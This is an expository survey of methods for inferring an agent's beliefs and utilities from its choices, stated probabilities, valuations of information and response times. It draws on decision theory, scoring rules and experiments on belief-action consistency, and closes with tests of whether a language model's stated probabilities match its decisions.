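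Each goal is either a sequence of steps, such as going to a certain place, pressing a button and getting a certain result, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem does not assume that the agent's preferences satisfy axioms like Savage's.

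Suppose a robot's wheels sometimes slip, so its attempts to move right from a certain square succeed with an unknown probability p. The analyst asks it to make ten attempts, returning to the square after each one, and to finish with either at most r successes or more than r. The robot cannot change p, so it should aim for whichever outcome is more likely. The two options require different first moves, so the robot's first move shows which one it has chosen.

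The analyst repeats the choice between "more than r" and "at most r" successes for different values of r. If p is 0.7, the chance of more than 6 successes is 65%, so the robot chooses "more than 6". The chance of at most 7 is 62%, so it chooses "at most 7". From this switch, the analyst can infer that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The method resembles Savage's way of comparing events through bets.

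Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p = 0.5 and an agent always achieves the best possible performance, goals of depth 51 guarantee an error of at most 0.1. An agent with a failure rate of 50% would need to handle goals of depth 101 for the same guarantee. For rare events, the error can be large compared with p, so a capable agent may still know little about them.

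An agent that only pursues immediate results doesn't reveal how likely it thinks each act is to work, because it only has to know which act is most likely to work.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 situations and 5 acts. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents could handle. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to extract an accurate model, at least in small artificial environments.

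The theorem shows that an agent that performs well must have captured the real probabilities. To find out what an agent believes, rightly or wrongly, an analyst can instead assume that it performs well by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model. For example, if a robot wrongly believed that p was 0.9, the analyst would infer 0.9 from its answers.

### A query with two simple goals

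The goals in this procedure are complicated because the robot has to take into account all 120 orders in which ten attempts can produce exactly 7 successes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that choices between just two sequences are enough.

For example, the analyst can ask the robot either to succeed on both of its next two attempts or to fail on the next one. The best possible chance is p² for two successes and 1 − p for a failure. If a robot that chooses optimally aims for two successes, then

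p² ≥ 1 − p

and p must be at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. If it would rather aim for one failure than three successes, p³ is at most 1 − p, so p is at most 0.682. If it then prefers five successes to two failures, p⁵ is at least (1 − p)², which raises the lower limit to 0.654. Three answers have narrowed p to a range of less than 0.03.

A robot that may fall short of the best possible chance by up to 10% reveals slightly less. Choosing two successes over one failure then shows only that p² is at least 0.9(1 − p), so p is at least 0.6. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n as the sequences get longer, if the failure rate is below 50%.

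Cifuentes also extends the original procedure to agents that choose at random. For these agents, the failure rate must be below 50%, because an agent that chose between two goals by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing.

This result also holds when the agent can't fully observe its situation. Even a robot with no sensors would reveal p. It has no deadline, so by moving at random it will eventually make as many attempts as the goal requires. Its only real decision is the first move, which depends on p. But the goals concern where the robot actually is, so it could achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying probabilities. The result might also be false if the agent were penalised for taking too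 long.

### Agents that are good at only some goals

Real agents are usually competent at some things and not at others. If an agent's chance of getting past some obstacle is 90% of the best possible, its chance of doing so 50 times in a row is only about 0.5% of the best possible. More generally, *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent's policy is suboptimal and depends only on the goal and the agent's current situation, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal at which its failure rate exceeds δ.

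They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. The agent chooses between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. The larger number is at least as likely when p is at least (r + 1)/(n + 1). In nine attempts, for example, an optimal robot that prefers exactly 7 successes to exactly 6 shows that p is at least 0.7, and if it also prefers 7 to 8, p is at most 0.8. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, the error is at most

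1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

In one comparison at depth 100, this gave a limit of 0.67%, while the formula of Richens and colleagues gave 5.31%.

To certify a transition, however, the analyst needs an independent estimate of its real probability, for example from a simulator. The certificate shows that the agent's choices agree with this estimate, which the analyst already had. Lu and colleagues prove that the analyst can be badly misled without such an estimate. If an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as good performance.

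They also tried the method in a maze with 625 squares. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, it often got stuck in loops. An analyst could use such a test to decide which tasks to trust an agent with, but not to find out what a poorly performing agent believes.

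### When the analyst knows neither

An analyst who knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its goals cannot infer both from a single policy. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that this is impossible even in principle without further assumptions. In an environment with 20 situations and 5 acts, a policy that assigns a probability to each act in each situation has 80 free numbers, while the beliefs alone require 1,900.

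Suppose a doctor never prescribes the drug. At least three explanations fit, if all three doctors agree that 75% of treated patients recover within a week:

| Doctor | Believed chance of recovery without the drug | x | y | γ | Expected harm with the drug | Expected harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreads side effects | 25% | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| Overestimates natural recovery | 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.75 | 3.33 |
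| Impatient | 25% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.43 | 3.20 |

The doctor who dreads side effects has an unusual goal but correct beliefs, while the one who overestimates natural recovery has an ordinary goal. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real frequencies. An analyst who made that assumption here, and took γ to be 0.8, would conclude that all three doctors considered a week of side effects worse than a week of illness. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, similarly warns that if the analyst leaves something out of the model, the inferred rewards can reflect the agent's beliefs or constraints. For example, a commuter who thinks a bridge is closed may appear to dislike bridges.

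Changing the environment can help tell the three doctors apart. If a large trial convinces them all that 25% of patients recover without the drug, the one who overestimated natural recovery will start prescribing it and the other two will not. If those two were offered a different drug that had the same side effects and completely relieved this week's symptoms but didn't speed up recovery, the impatient doctor would prescribe it and the one who dreads side effects would not. But the analyst has to know what the doctors believe about each new environment. If one of them ignores the trial, the analyst will mistake that doctor's unchanged belief for an unusual goal.

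Assigning goals lets the analyst measure the doctors' beliefs directly. The analyst could let each doctor choose between two bets with the same prize, one that the next untreated patient will recover within a week and the other that the next two will both stay ill. A doctor who puts the chance of recovery at 25% will choose the second bet, because she gives it a 56% chance of winning. A doctor who puts the chance of recovery at 50% will choose the first, because he gives the second only a 25% chance. With enough such questions, the analyst can estimate the doctors' beliefs and then use their ordinary prescriptions to learn about their utilities.

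This works only if the agent pursues the goals it is given. A doctor who can't bear to profit from patients staying ill might predict a recovery however unlikely it seems. The analyst would then learn little about the doctor's beliefs, just as Mrs Smith would learn little about her devastated husband's beliefs from his bets.

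## What does a report of the agent's calculation add?

Suppose the doctor now explains the decision. The explanation might include a probability, a utility, an expected utility or a step of reasoning, and the analyst would learn something different from each. Assume for now that the explanation is accurate.

The doctor did not treat before the test but treated after a positive result that tripled the odds. These choices put o × k between 1/3 and 1, where o is the odds of pneumonia before the test and k is the cost ratio. If the doctor says that the probability of pneumonia before the test was 0.2, then o is 1/4 and k must be between 4/3 and 4. The doctor therefore considers a missed case worse than a needless treatment. Observing more tests and prescriptions could not have shown this, no matter how many there were. If the doctor instead says that k is 2.5, then o must be between 2/15 and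 2/5, which puts the probability of pneumonia before the test between 12% and 29%.

The doctor might instead report the expected loss of each act, which is how much worse it is, on average, than doing the right thing in each state. If a needless treatment has a loss of 1, the expected loss of treating is 1 − p and the expected loss of not treating is p × k. A doctor who reports expected losses of 0.8 for treating and 0.5 for not treating must have a p of 0.2 and a k of 2.5.

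This works only if the analyst knows the unit. Suppose the doctor gives the losses as 56 points for treating and 35 for not treating, without saying how many points a needless treatment costs. Dividing the second loss by the first gives o × k = 35/56 = 0.625. This is an exact value, where the choices gave only a range, but the analyst still can't determine o and k separately. Odds of 1/4, a cost ratio of 2.5 and a cost of 70 points for a needless treatment would fit the report, but so would odds of 1/2, a cost ratio of 1.25 and a cost of 84 points.

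A doctor who says only that not treating was better by 0.3, with a needless treatment again costing 1, gives the analyst a single equation:

(1 − p) − p × k = 0.3

This holds if p is 0.2 and k is 2.5, but also if p is 0.35 and k is 1.

### Counting the unknowns

An analyst can infer from a choice only that the chosen option's expected utility was at least as high as that of the alternatives. If the agent also reports the expected utility it calculated, the analyst has an equation relating the agent's probabilities and utilities. A reported probability or utility gives the analyst one of these two factors separately, whereas choices depend only on their product.

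With more than two states, the analyst can work out how much each kind of report reveals by counting unknowns. Suppose the doctor is still deciding whether to treat, but the patient could have any of n conditions, each of which is a state. The analyst knows which act is right in each state. There are n − 1 unknown probabilities, because the last one follows from the others. There are also n harms, one for choosing wrongly in each state, but one of them can serve as the unit, so there are 2n − 2 unknowns in total.

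| What the analyst learns | Equations | Unknowns left | Left with 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which act the doctor chose | 0 | 2n − 2 | 8 |
| The difference in expected utility | 1 | 2n − 3 | 7 |
| The expected loss of each act | 2 | 2n − 4 | 6 |
| Every probability | n − 1 | n − 1 | 4 |
| Every harm | n − 1 | n − 1 | 4 |
| Every probability and every harm | 2n − 2 | 0 | 0 |

When there were two states, the two expected losses determined all the probabilities and harms, but with five states they leave six unknowns. The analyst can, however, combine reports about several patients. If the doctor gives all the probabilities for each of four patients, along with the difference in expected utility between treating and not treating each one, the analyst has four linear equations for the four remaining harms. These equations determine the harms as long as the patients' probabilities differ so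 that no equation follows from the others.

### When a reported probability is not enough

Whether the analyst should ask about probabilities or utilities depends on which of them the agent's choices don't reveal. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, describe a concert producer who hires an agent to run an advertising campaign. High demand brings in $200, moderate demand $100 and low demand $30. A wide campaign rules out low demand but takes more effort than a narrow one, and the producer cannot see which campaign the agent runs. Both think the three levels of demand are equally likely under a narrow campaign, but the producer doesn't know that the agent thinks so and tries to infer the agent's probabilities from bets.

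The agent envies the producer, so money is worth 1.5 times as much to the agent when demand is moderate as when it is high, and 2.5 times as much when demand is low. The bets therefore suggest that the agent assigns probabilities of 20% to high demand, 30% to moderate demand and 50% to low demand. Using these figures, the producer offers $16 if demand is high or moderate and nothing if it is low. The producer expects the agent to run a wide campaign, which would leave the producer an average of $134. But the agent prefers a narrow campaign under this contract, which leaves the producer an average of about $99.

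An accurate report of the agent's probabilities would have prevented this. The producer could have used it with the bets to work out what money was worth to the agent at each level of demand. The producer would then have known that $24 was enough to get a wide campaign, leaving an average of $126.

In a second version, the agent enjoys seeing the producer do badly, whatever the pay, and this envy doesn't change what money is worth to the agent. The bets now reveal the agent's probabilities correctly, so the producer would learn nothing new from a reported probability. But the contract fails again, because the producer offers $36 and the agent still runs a narrow campaign. The agent prefers it because a narrow campaign leaves a chance that the concert will flop. The producer could have foreseen this only from a report about the agent's utilities.

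### What the doctor learned from the test

So far, the analyst has assumed the doctor agrees that a positive result triples the odds of pneumonia. The decision to treat cannot confirm this. If the doctor thinks a positive result multiplies the odds by L, treating shows only that L × o × k is at least 1.

A reported updating step reveals L directly. If the doctor says that the positive result raised the probability from 0.2 to 3/7 (about 0.43), the odds went from 1/4 to 3/4, so L is 3. The doctor must think that ill patients are three times as likely as healthy ones to test positive, but the two probabilities could be 90% and 30%, or 60% and 20%. If the doctor adds that a negative result would have lowered the probability of illness to 1/9, only 60% and 20% fit. With 90% and 30%, a negative result would have lowered it to 1/29.

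Expected losses also become more informative if the doctor reports them again after the test. Before the test, the doctor gave 56 points for treating and 35 for not treating. Suppose that after the positive result the figures are 40 and 75. Write h for the unknown number of points that a needless treatment costs. The expected loss of treating is h/(1 + o) before the test and h/(1 + 3o) after it, so

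(1 + 3o)/(1 + o) = 56/40 = 1.4

and o is 1/4. The cost ratio is therefore 2.5, and h is 70. The rival doctor with odds of 1/2 and a cost ratio of 1.25 would also have reported 56 and 35 before the test, but 33.6 and 63 after it.

Both doctors make the same choice after every test result, and only the sizes of their reported losses differ. The analyst therefore has to assume that a point means the same thing before and after the test. If a doctor gets tired and starts giving every harm fewer points, the analyst will mistake the change for a belief about pneumonia.

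### Which tests the doctor would want

An agent can also reveal part of its calculation by saying which information it would like to have. Information is useful to an expected-utility maximiser only if it might change its choice. A doctor with a cost ratio of 2.5 treats when the probability of pneumonia is at least 2/7, or about 28.6%. If the probability is currently 20%, a test that could move it only to 12% or 28% would be worthless to this doctor, since neither result would lead to treatment. A test that could move it to 10% or 30% would be worth a little.

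Suppose the analyst knows that the doctor starts at 20% and doesn't treat without a test. If the doctor would be indifferent to the first test but would like the second, the threshold must be between 28% and 30%, so the cost ratio is between about 2.33 and 2.57.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, proves a general version of this. The analyst knows the states and that the agent updates by Bayes' theorem and maximises expected utility, but doesn't know the utilities or even which acts are available. If the agent has finitely many acts worth taking, some finite list of rankings of information sources identifies how many such acts there are and exactly which beliefs make each one best. The analyst could then predict what the agent would do after any evidence, but wouldn't learn what the acts are called.

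Whitmeyer's proof uses sources that take the agent exactly to the edge of the region where an act is best. An analyst would have to know where the edges are to choose these sources in advance. In practice, the analyst would have to narrow down where the edges are, as with the two tests.

The analyst can't learn the scale of the utilities from rankings alone, because doubling every harm doubles the value of every test and leaves the order of the tests unchanged. Whitmeyer shows that the analyst can identify the utilities if the agent also reports finitely many differences in value, such as that one source is worth 10 units more than another. The exception is any amount that the agent gains or loses in a state whatever it does, such as the 1,000 units that Mr Smith would lose if his wife died.

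The analyst doesn't need to know the agent's initial probabilities to work out what every source is worth to it. But this also means that these valuations can't reveal the initial probabilities. Take the test that is positive for 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Without it, the doctor would not treat and would have an expected loss of 35 points. With it, the doctor would still miss 40% of the ill and would needlessly treat 20% of the healthy, so the expected loss would be

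0.4 × 35 + 0.2 × 56 = 25.2

The test is therefore worth 9.8 points. The calculation uses only the figures 35 and 56, which the two rival doctors share, so both would value this test, and any other, equally. They disagree about how bad things will be after a positive result (40 points for the first doctor, 33.6 for the second) and about how likely that result is (28% and 33%), but these differences cancel out when they value the test beforehand.

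### How long the decision took

Response times can provide evidence about a calculation that the agent never reports, because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. A doctor who hesitates between two treatments, for example, may consider them about equally good, even if she explains nothing.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use this in *Time Will Tell* to solve a problem with noisy choices. The logit model assumes that mistakes follow a particular pattern. Without some assumption of this kind, we can't infer which option has the higher average utility from how often the agent chooses each one. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20, and its attitude to risk varies between choices. The agent takes the certain payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has a slightly higher average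 utility because the agent strongly prefers it the other 40% of the time.

Their main assumption is that the agent decides faster when the difference in utility at that moment is larger. Strong but infrequent preferences then show up as quick choices. Suppose the agent chooses x with probability q and y with probability 1 − q. Write F_x(t) for the share of its choices of x that take no longer than t, and F_y(t) for the same share of its choices of y. If

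F_y(t) ≤ q/(1 − q) × F_x(t)

for every t, then x has at least as high an average utility as y, whatever the pattern of the noise. Put more simply, the agent must choose x at least as often as y among its decisions up to any given time.

Suppose a doctor treats 60 out of 100 similar patients. If prescriptions outnumber refusals among the decisions made within any given time, the doctor on average considers treating better. But if 20 of the refusals and only 5 of the prescriptions took less than five seconds, this condition fails. The doctor might lean slightly towards treating most of the time and be strongly against it the rest of the time. An analyst who assumes that the noise is symmetric, as in the logit model, would miss this possibility. If the noise is symmetric, the condition always holds for the better option, so an analyst who uses the condition can still identify that option.

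With symmetric noise, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the agent never compared. Suppose the doctor chooses drug Z over drug X 80% of the time, and let v be the average difference in utility between them. Because the noise is symmetric, the difference is above 2v as often as it is below zero, which is 20% of the time. The fastest quarter of the choices of Z (20% out of 80%) are therefore those where the difference is above 2v, and the slowest of these gives the response time for a difference of exactly 2v. The analyst can do the same for Z and a third drug, Y, using the percentile that matches that choice frequency. If the time for X is longer than the time for Y, then X is closer to Z in utility, so the doctor prefers X to Y.

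Response times can also help distinguish a careful doctor from one who sees more at stake, which the logit model could not do. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, an agent accumulates noisy evidence until it has enough for one option. Let v now be the speed at which the evidence builds up, which depends on the difference in utility, and let b be the amount of evidence the agent requires. If the noise has a standard size, the log odds of choosing the better option are 2bv. If each choice of the better option counts as 1 and each choice of the other as −1, the average choice divided by the average response time is v/b. Choices therefore give the product of v and b, and adding response times gives their ratio, so together they identify both. If two doctors each treat 88% of similar patients but one takes four times as long, the slower doctor gathers evidence half as fast and requires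 twice as much of it.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, base an estimation method on this ratio. They applied it to an experiment by Amasino and colleagues on choices between outcomes at different times. For each subject, they fitted the model to 100 choices and tested it on 40, and it mispredicted 6% of the test choices on average. A model fitted without response times predicted less well and made people appear less patient. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a sign of how strong a preference is, to train reward models, which learn from people's comparisons what an AI system should aim for.

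Response times can't separate o from k. A quick prescription may mean that pneumonia seemed very likely or that missing it seemed terrible. Other causes of delay can also mislead the analyst. If prescribing requires a longer form than not prescribing, the doctor's prescriptions will look hesitant. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their main result still holds when response times vary randomly, but only if this variation doesn't systematically reverse the link between large differences and fast decisions.

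### Paying for honest probabilities

An agent asked for a probability may have no reason to think carefully about it or to state it honestly. As Baccelli notes, one purpose of inferring beliefs from bets is to find those the agent is ready to act on. A proper scoring rule combines reports with bets by paying the agent according to its reported probability and what happens, with the highest expected payment for an honest report.

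The most common formula is the quadratic rule. Suppose the doctor believes that the probability of pneumonia is p and reports r. The analyst pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the patient has pneumonia and 1 − r² if not. The expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The doctor can change only the last term, which is zero when r equals p and lowers the payment otherwise. The incentive to avoid small errors is fairly weak. If the maximum payment is $100, a doctor who believes the probability is 0.2 but reports 0.3 loses $1 on average.

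This derivation assumes that the doctor wants the highest expected payment, which is true only if every dollar matters equally. Otherwise, raising the report slightly brings in more money if the patient is ill, in proportion to 1 − r, and less if the patient is healthy, in proportion to r. At the best report, the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss, so

r/(1 − r) = o × u′(payment if ill)/u′(payment if healthy)

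where u′ is again the rate at which extra money adds utility. The reported odds are the true odds multiplied by a ratio of marginal utilities, and the analyst is back to one number that combines a belief with a value.

For example, suppose the maximum payment is $100 and the doctor's utility is the square root of the payment. A doctor whose probability is 0.2 will report about 0.26, because this brings the two possible payments closer together. An analyst who treated 0.26 as the doctor's actual probability would put k between 0.93 and 2.8, instead of between 4/3 and 4, and could no longer tell whether the doctor considers a missed case worse. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 that under the quadratic rule, risk-averse agents report something close to equal probabilities, while risk-seekers exaggerate how sure they are.

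*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares scoring rules with lotteries, like the earlier choice between a bet on pneumonia and a spin of the wheel, and with promissory notes, which pay out if the event happens. All three methods give the right probability if utility is linear in money. If it is not, lotteries still work as long as the expert has nothing else to gain or lose from the event. Even then, scoring rules and promissory notes approach the right probability only as the payments shrink towards zero. But tiny payments give the doctor little reason to be careful. With a maximum payment of $1, a doctor whose probability is 0.2 loses an average of one cent by reporting 0.3.

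If the expert has other stakes in the event and utility is not linear, all three methods can fail, as bets did with the ice-cream seller.

Researchers have two main ways to correct for the shape of the utility function. One is to adjust the reports to recover the underlying beliefs, which *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) discusses. An analyst who learned from separate choices that the doctor has square-root utility could convert the report of 0.26 back to 0.2. The other is to pay the doctor in chances of winning one fixed prize. Expected utility is always linear in the chance of winning, so the doctor should report 0.2 whatever the shape of the utility function. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) found evidence that people behave as if their utility were linear when the quadratic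 rule pays this way. Neither correction removes the effect of other stakes or of state-dependent utility.

### Combining stated beliefs with choices

In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) finds it hard to defend economists' usual assumption that people's beliefs are correct. For example, a teenager deciding whether to go to college has to estimate how much a degree will raise their earnings, and even labour economists, who have far more data, disagree about the answer.

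Surveys show that only some beliefs are accurate. In a 1994 American survey that Manski describes, men in the labour force gave themselves an average 15% chance of having no health insurance a year later, and 15% of the men in the next year's sample had none. But they put the chance of a burglary at 16%, and only 5% of the next sample reported one. An analyst who assumed that these men knew the true risk would conclude that a man who bought a burglar alarm dreads burglary about three times as much as he really does.

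Manski uses the ultimatum game to show how beliefs and values can be confused. A proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have often seen this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski considers proposers with three possible beliefs about the responder and two possible goals. Some want as much money as possible for themselves, and others care equally about both players' payoffs. With $12 to divide, their best offers are:

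| Believed chance that the responder accepts | Wants money | Cares about both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of $0, rising to 100% at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| 0% for an offer of $0, rising to 100% at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| 0% for an offer of $0, rising to 100% at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer half, or $6, so the offer alone doesn't show whether the proposer cares about fairness. The same offer shows concern for both players if the proposer also reports the first belief, and self-interest if the proposer reports the third. With the second belief, both kinds of proposer offer $6, so the analyst would need a different game to tell them apart.

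Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population Using Experimental Decisions*, combined stated beliefs with choices in a large representative sample of the Dutch population. According to their supplement, the 1,213 participants included 377 proposers and 335 responders in the ultimatum game. They asked 195 of the proposers how likely responders were to accept various offers, and the other 182 how likely responders were to reject them. The other participants played a dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse, so beliefs about refusal don't affect the offer.

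The researchers found that people dislike getting less than the other player, and that this dislike grows with the gap, but more and more slowly. In *Actions and Beliefs* (2005), an earlier version of the study, they compared a model that used the proposers' stated beliefs with one that assumed correct beliefs. The model with stated beliefs predicted behaviour better and attributed less of it to noise. Preferences also affected offers less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, because proposers in the ultimatum game had to consider what the responder might do. An analyst who ignored their beliefs could have mistaken some of this caution for generosity.

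The analyst can also ask people what they would choose. Manski points out that the analyst then doesn't need to know how people make decisions, but does need their predictions about their own behaviour to be right on average. If the analyst instead combines stated beliefs with real choices, the beliefs can be wrong as long as people report them faithfully, but the analyst has to make assumptions about people's preferences. Meango, Henry and Mourifie (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, use both hypothetical and actual choices. The analyst learns from the hypothetical choices how people differ in ways that can't otherwise be observed, and can then correct for these differences when studying the actual choices.

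Some people may not have a precise probability to report. Manski suggests letting them give a range, so that someone who has no idea can answer "0 to 100 percent" instead of "50 percent". If the doctor says that the probability of pneumonia before the test was between 15% and 25%, and acts on a single value in that range, the cost ratio could be anywhere from 1 to about 5.7. That range is much wider than a report of exactly 20% would give, but it doesn't assume precision the doctor never had.

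A stated belief describes what the agent thought at the time, and it may change in new circumstances. If a hospital introduces a guideline recommending more antibiotics, the doctor may prescribe more because the guideline makes pneumonia seem more common. To predict this, an analyst who had perfectly measured the doctor's probabilities and cost ratio before the change would still need to know how the doctor forms beliefs. Manski considered belief formation a large subject about which little was known.

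## How can a reported calculation be checked against decisions?

If a doctor reports a probability of 0.2 for pneumonia and a cost ratio of 2.5, those numbers imply a decision. The odds of pneumonia times the cost ratio, o × k, is 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625. This is below 1, so the doctor should not treat. If the doctor treats anyway, at least one of the numbers is wrong, the doctor made a mistake, or the doctor does not choose by expected utility.

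### Do people act on the probabilities they state?

Economists have made this kind of comparison in games, where the best act depends on what the opponent does. Each player chooses an act and states a probability for each act the opponent could choose. The player's choice is a best response if it has the highest expected payoff under those probabilities.

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play a simple game 60 times, each with the same opponent throughout. Both players chose green or red. One player in each pair received these payoffs, and the other received 8 minus the same amount:

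| | Opponent chooses green | Opponent chooses red |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 6 | 3 |
| Red | 3 | 5 |

If g is the probability that the opponent chooses green, green is a best response when 6g + 3(1 − g) ≥ 3g + 5(1 − g), or g ≥ 0.4. A player who puts g at 0.3 and then chooses green has not best responded. The students stated their probabilities before every round and earned up to 10 cents each time for accuracy, under a quadratic scoring rule.

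Two other experiments used games with three acts for each player, and people played each game only once. *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) used 14 such games, and *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) used ten.

| Experiment | Acts per player | Best responses | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
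| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | Just over 50% | 33% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% |

The rates of 75% and 67% are about equally good once we allow for chance, since both are roughly halfway between random choice and perfect consistency. The players in the 14 games did much worse. Their stated probabilities reflected deeper strategic thinking than their choices did, and the inconsistency was statistically significant even in a model that allowed for random mistakes.

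Rey-Biel's design may have made consistency easier. An earlier version of the study, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (2005), reports that 80 students with no background in economics predicted how many of ten opponents would choose each act, instead of giving a probability for one opponent. Payoffs were whole pounds, and the two players' payoffs always added to £12. In these games, 73% of choices were best responses to the students' stated beliefs.

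Many of the remaining choices were small mistakes. Judged by their own stated probabilities, the students lost on average 11% or 16% of the most they could have lost, depending on which side of the game they played. If they had always chosen the middle of their three acts, they would have lost 40% or 55%.

All these rates are calculated by assuming that players care only about their own money and value every dollar or pound equally. A player who gives up a little money for a fairer result would look inconsistent. Rey-Biel tested for this by offering an equal split of £6 each in some versions of the games and a split of £7 and £5 in others. This made no clear difference to people's choices, but £1 may have been too little to matter.

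### Does asking for a probability change the choice?

Asking people to state a probability could make them think harder about their opponent, so the choices the analyst observes may differ from the ones they would usually make. Rey-Biel had half the students choose in all ten games before hearing anything about beliefs, and found no significant difference between their choices and those of the other half. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also found mostly insignificant effects of asking.

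Nyarko and Schotter ran their game again with 26 students who never stated a probability. They concluded that asking for probabilities had made little difference, but their evidence is mixed. They fitted two models of how players learn from an opponent's past choices, and in one the difference between the groups was significant at the 5% level.

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking players to state their beliefs changed how they played a repeated game similar to Nyarko and Schotter's, but only for the player whose possible payoffs were very unequal. They also found that beliefs inferred from the opponent's past choices can predict play better than stated beliefs do. Nyarko and Schotter had found the opposite. In their experiment, best responses to the average of the opponent's past choices matched only about 55% of students' choices.

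The probabilities stated by Nyarko and Schotter's students also swung widely from round to round, and the students would have earned slightly more from the scoring rule by reporting that average instead. They may have chosen first and then stated a probability that justified the choice. Nyarko and Schotter could rule out only one version of this, in which students secretly based their choices on the average, because many choices fitted the stated probability and not the average. If a doctor decides to treat on a hunch and then reports whatever probability makes treatment look sensible, the report will agree with the decision without explaining it.

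### Why honest reports can fail to match

People may also have no single probability to report. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, describe someone who bets on their football team because a 60% chance of winning seems right, then remembers on the way home that a top scorer is injured and lowers the chance to 33%, without having learned anything new. In their model, an agent has a distribution of probabilities and draws one from it each time it needs one, so its report and its choice may rely on different draws.

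Suppose a doctor's cost ratio is 3, so the doctor treats when the probability of pneumonia is at least 25%. For a certain patient, the probability that comes to mind is 20% half the time and 40% the other half. If the doctor draws one probability for the report and another, independently, for the decision, the report and the decision will conflict half the time, even though the doctor is honest and never miscalculates.

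Wolff and Folli's 55 participants chose one of four boxes and won €7 if a randomly selected person from an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. Before each choice, the participants saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. About 68% of their choices were best responses to the probabilities they stated, compared with 25% for random choice. Seeing more of the earlier choices did not raise this rate. In the model, this can happen because information that contradicts what someone expected can leave them less sure.

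A further experiment tested the model more directly by asking people for the same probabilities again after seven seconds, with no new information. They often gave different answers, especially when they were more uncertain. An analyst can therefore ask twice to see how much an agent's answers vary. If the doctor's two answers are 20% and 40%, a decision to treat after the first answer is weak evidence of a misreport.

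### Two tests that do not assume a utility function

To calculate a best response, the analyst has to know the payoffs and assume that the player wants them. That assumption is reasonable for students who play for money, but not for a language model, which may not want anything the analyst can offer. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore develops tests that work whatever the agent's utilities are. In these tests, a model gives a probability in one conversation and makes a decision about the same case in another, so that stating the probability cannot influence the decision.

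The tests allow for agents that choose somewhat randomly. Write λ(a) for the probability that the agent chooses act a. The agent sets these probabilities to maximise

Σ λ(a)EU(a) − C(λ)

where C is a penalty that depends only on the choice probabilities. Its exact form can vary, but it must be strictly convex, which gives the agent a single best set of choice probabilities for each belief. The logit model is one example. Another is an agent that dislikes departing from some default way of behaving.

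The utilities may depend on the act and the state but not on the evidence. Otherwise any behaviour would fit, because the agent could value doing whatever it does in response to each piece of evidence.

#### The independence test

If a reported probability contains everything the agent knows about the state, the agent's act should not reveal anything more about it. Suppose the doctor reports a 20% probability of pneumonia for each of 100 patients and treats 30 of them. The analyst later finds out who was ill:

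| | Ill among the 30 treated | Ill among the 70 not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Report contains all the doctor knows | 6 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| Doctor knows more than the report | 12 (40%) | 8 (11%) |
| Report is too low but leaves nothing out | 12 (40%) | 28 (40%) |

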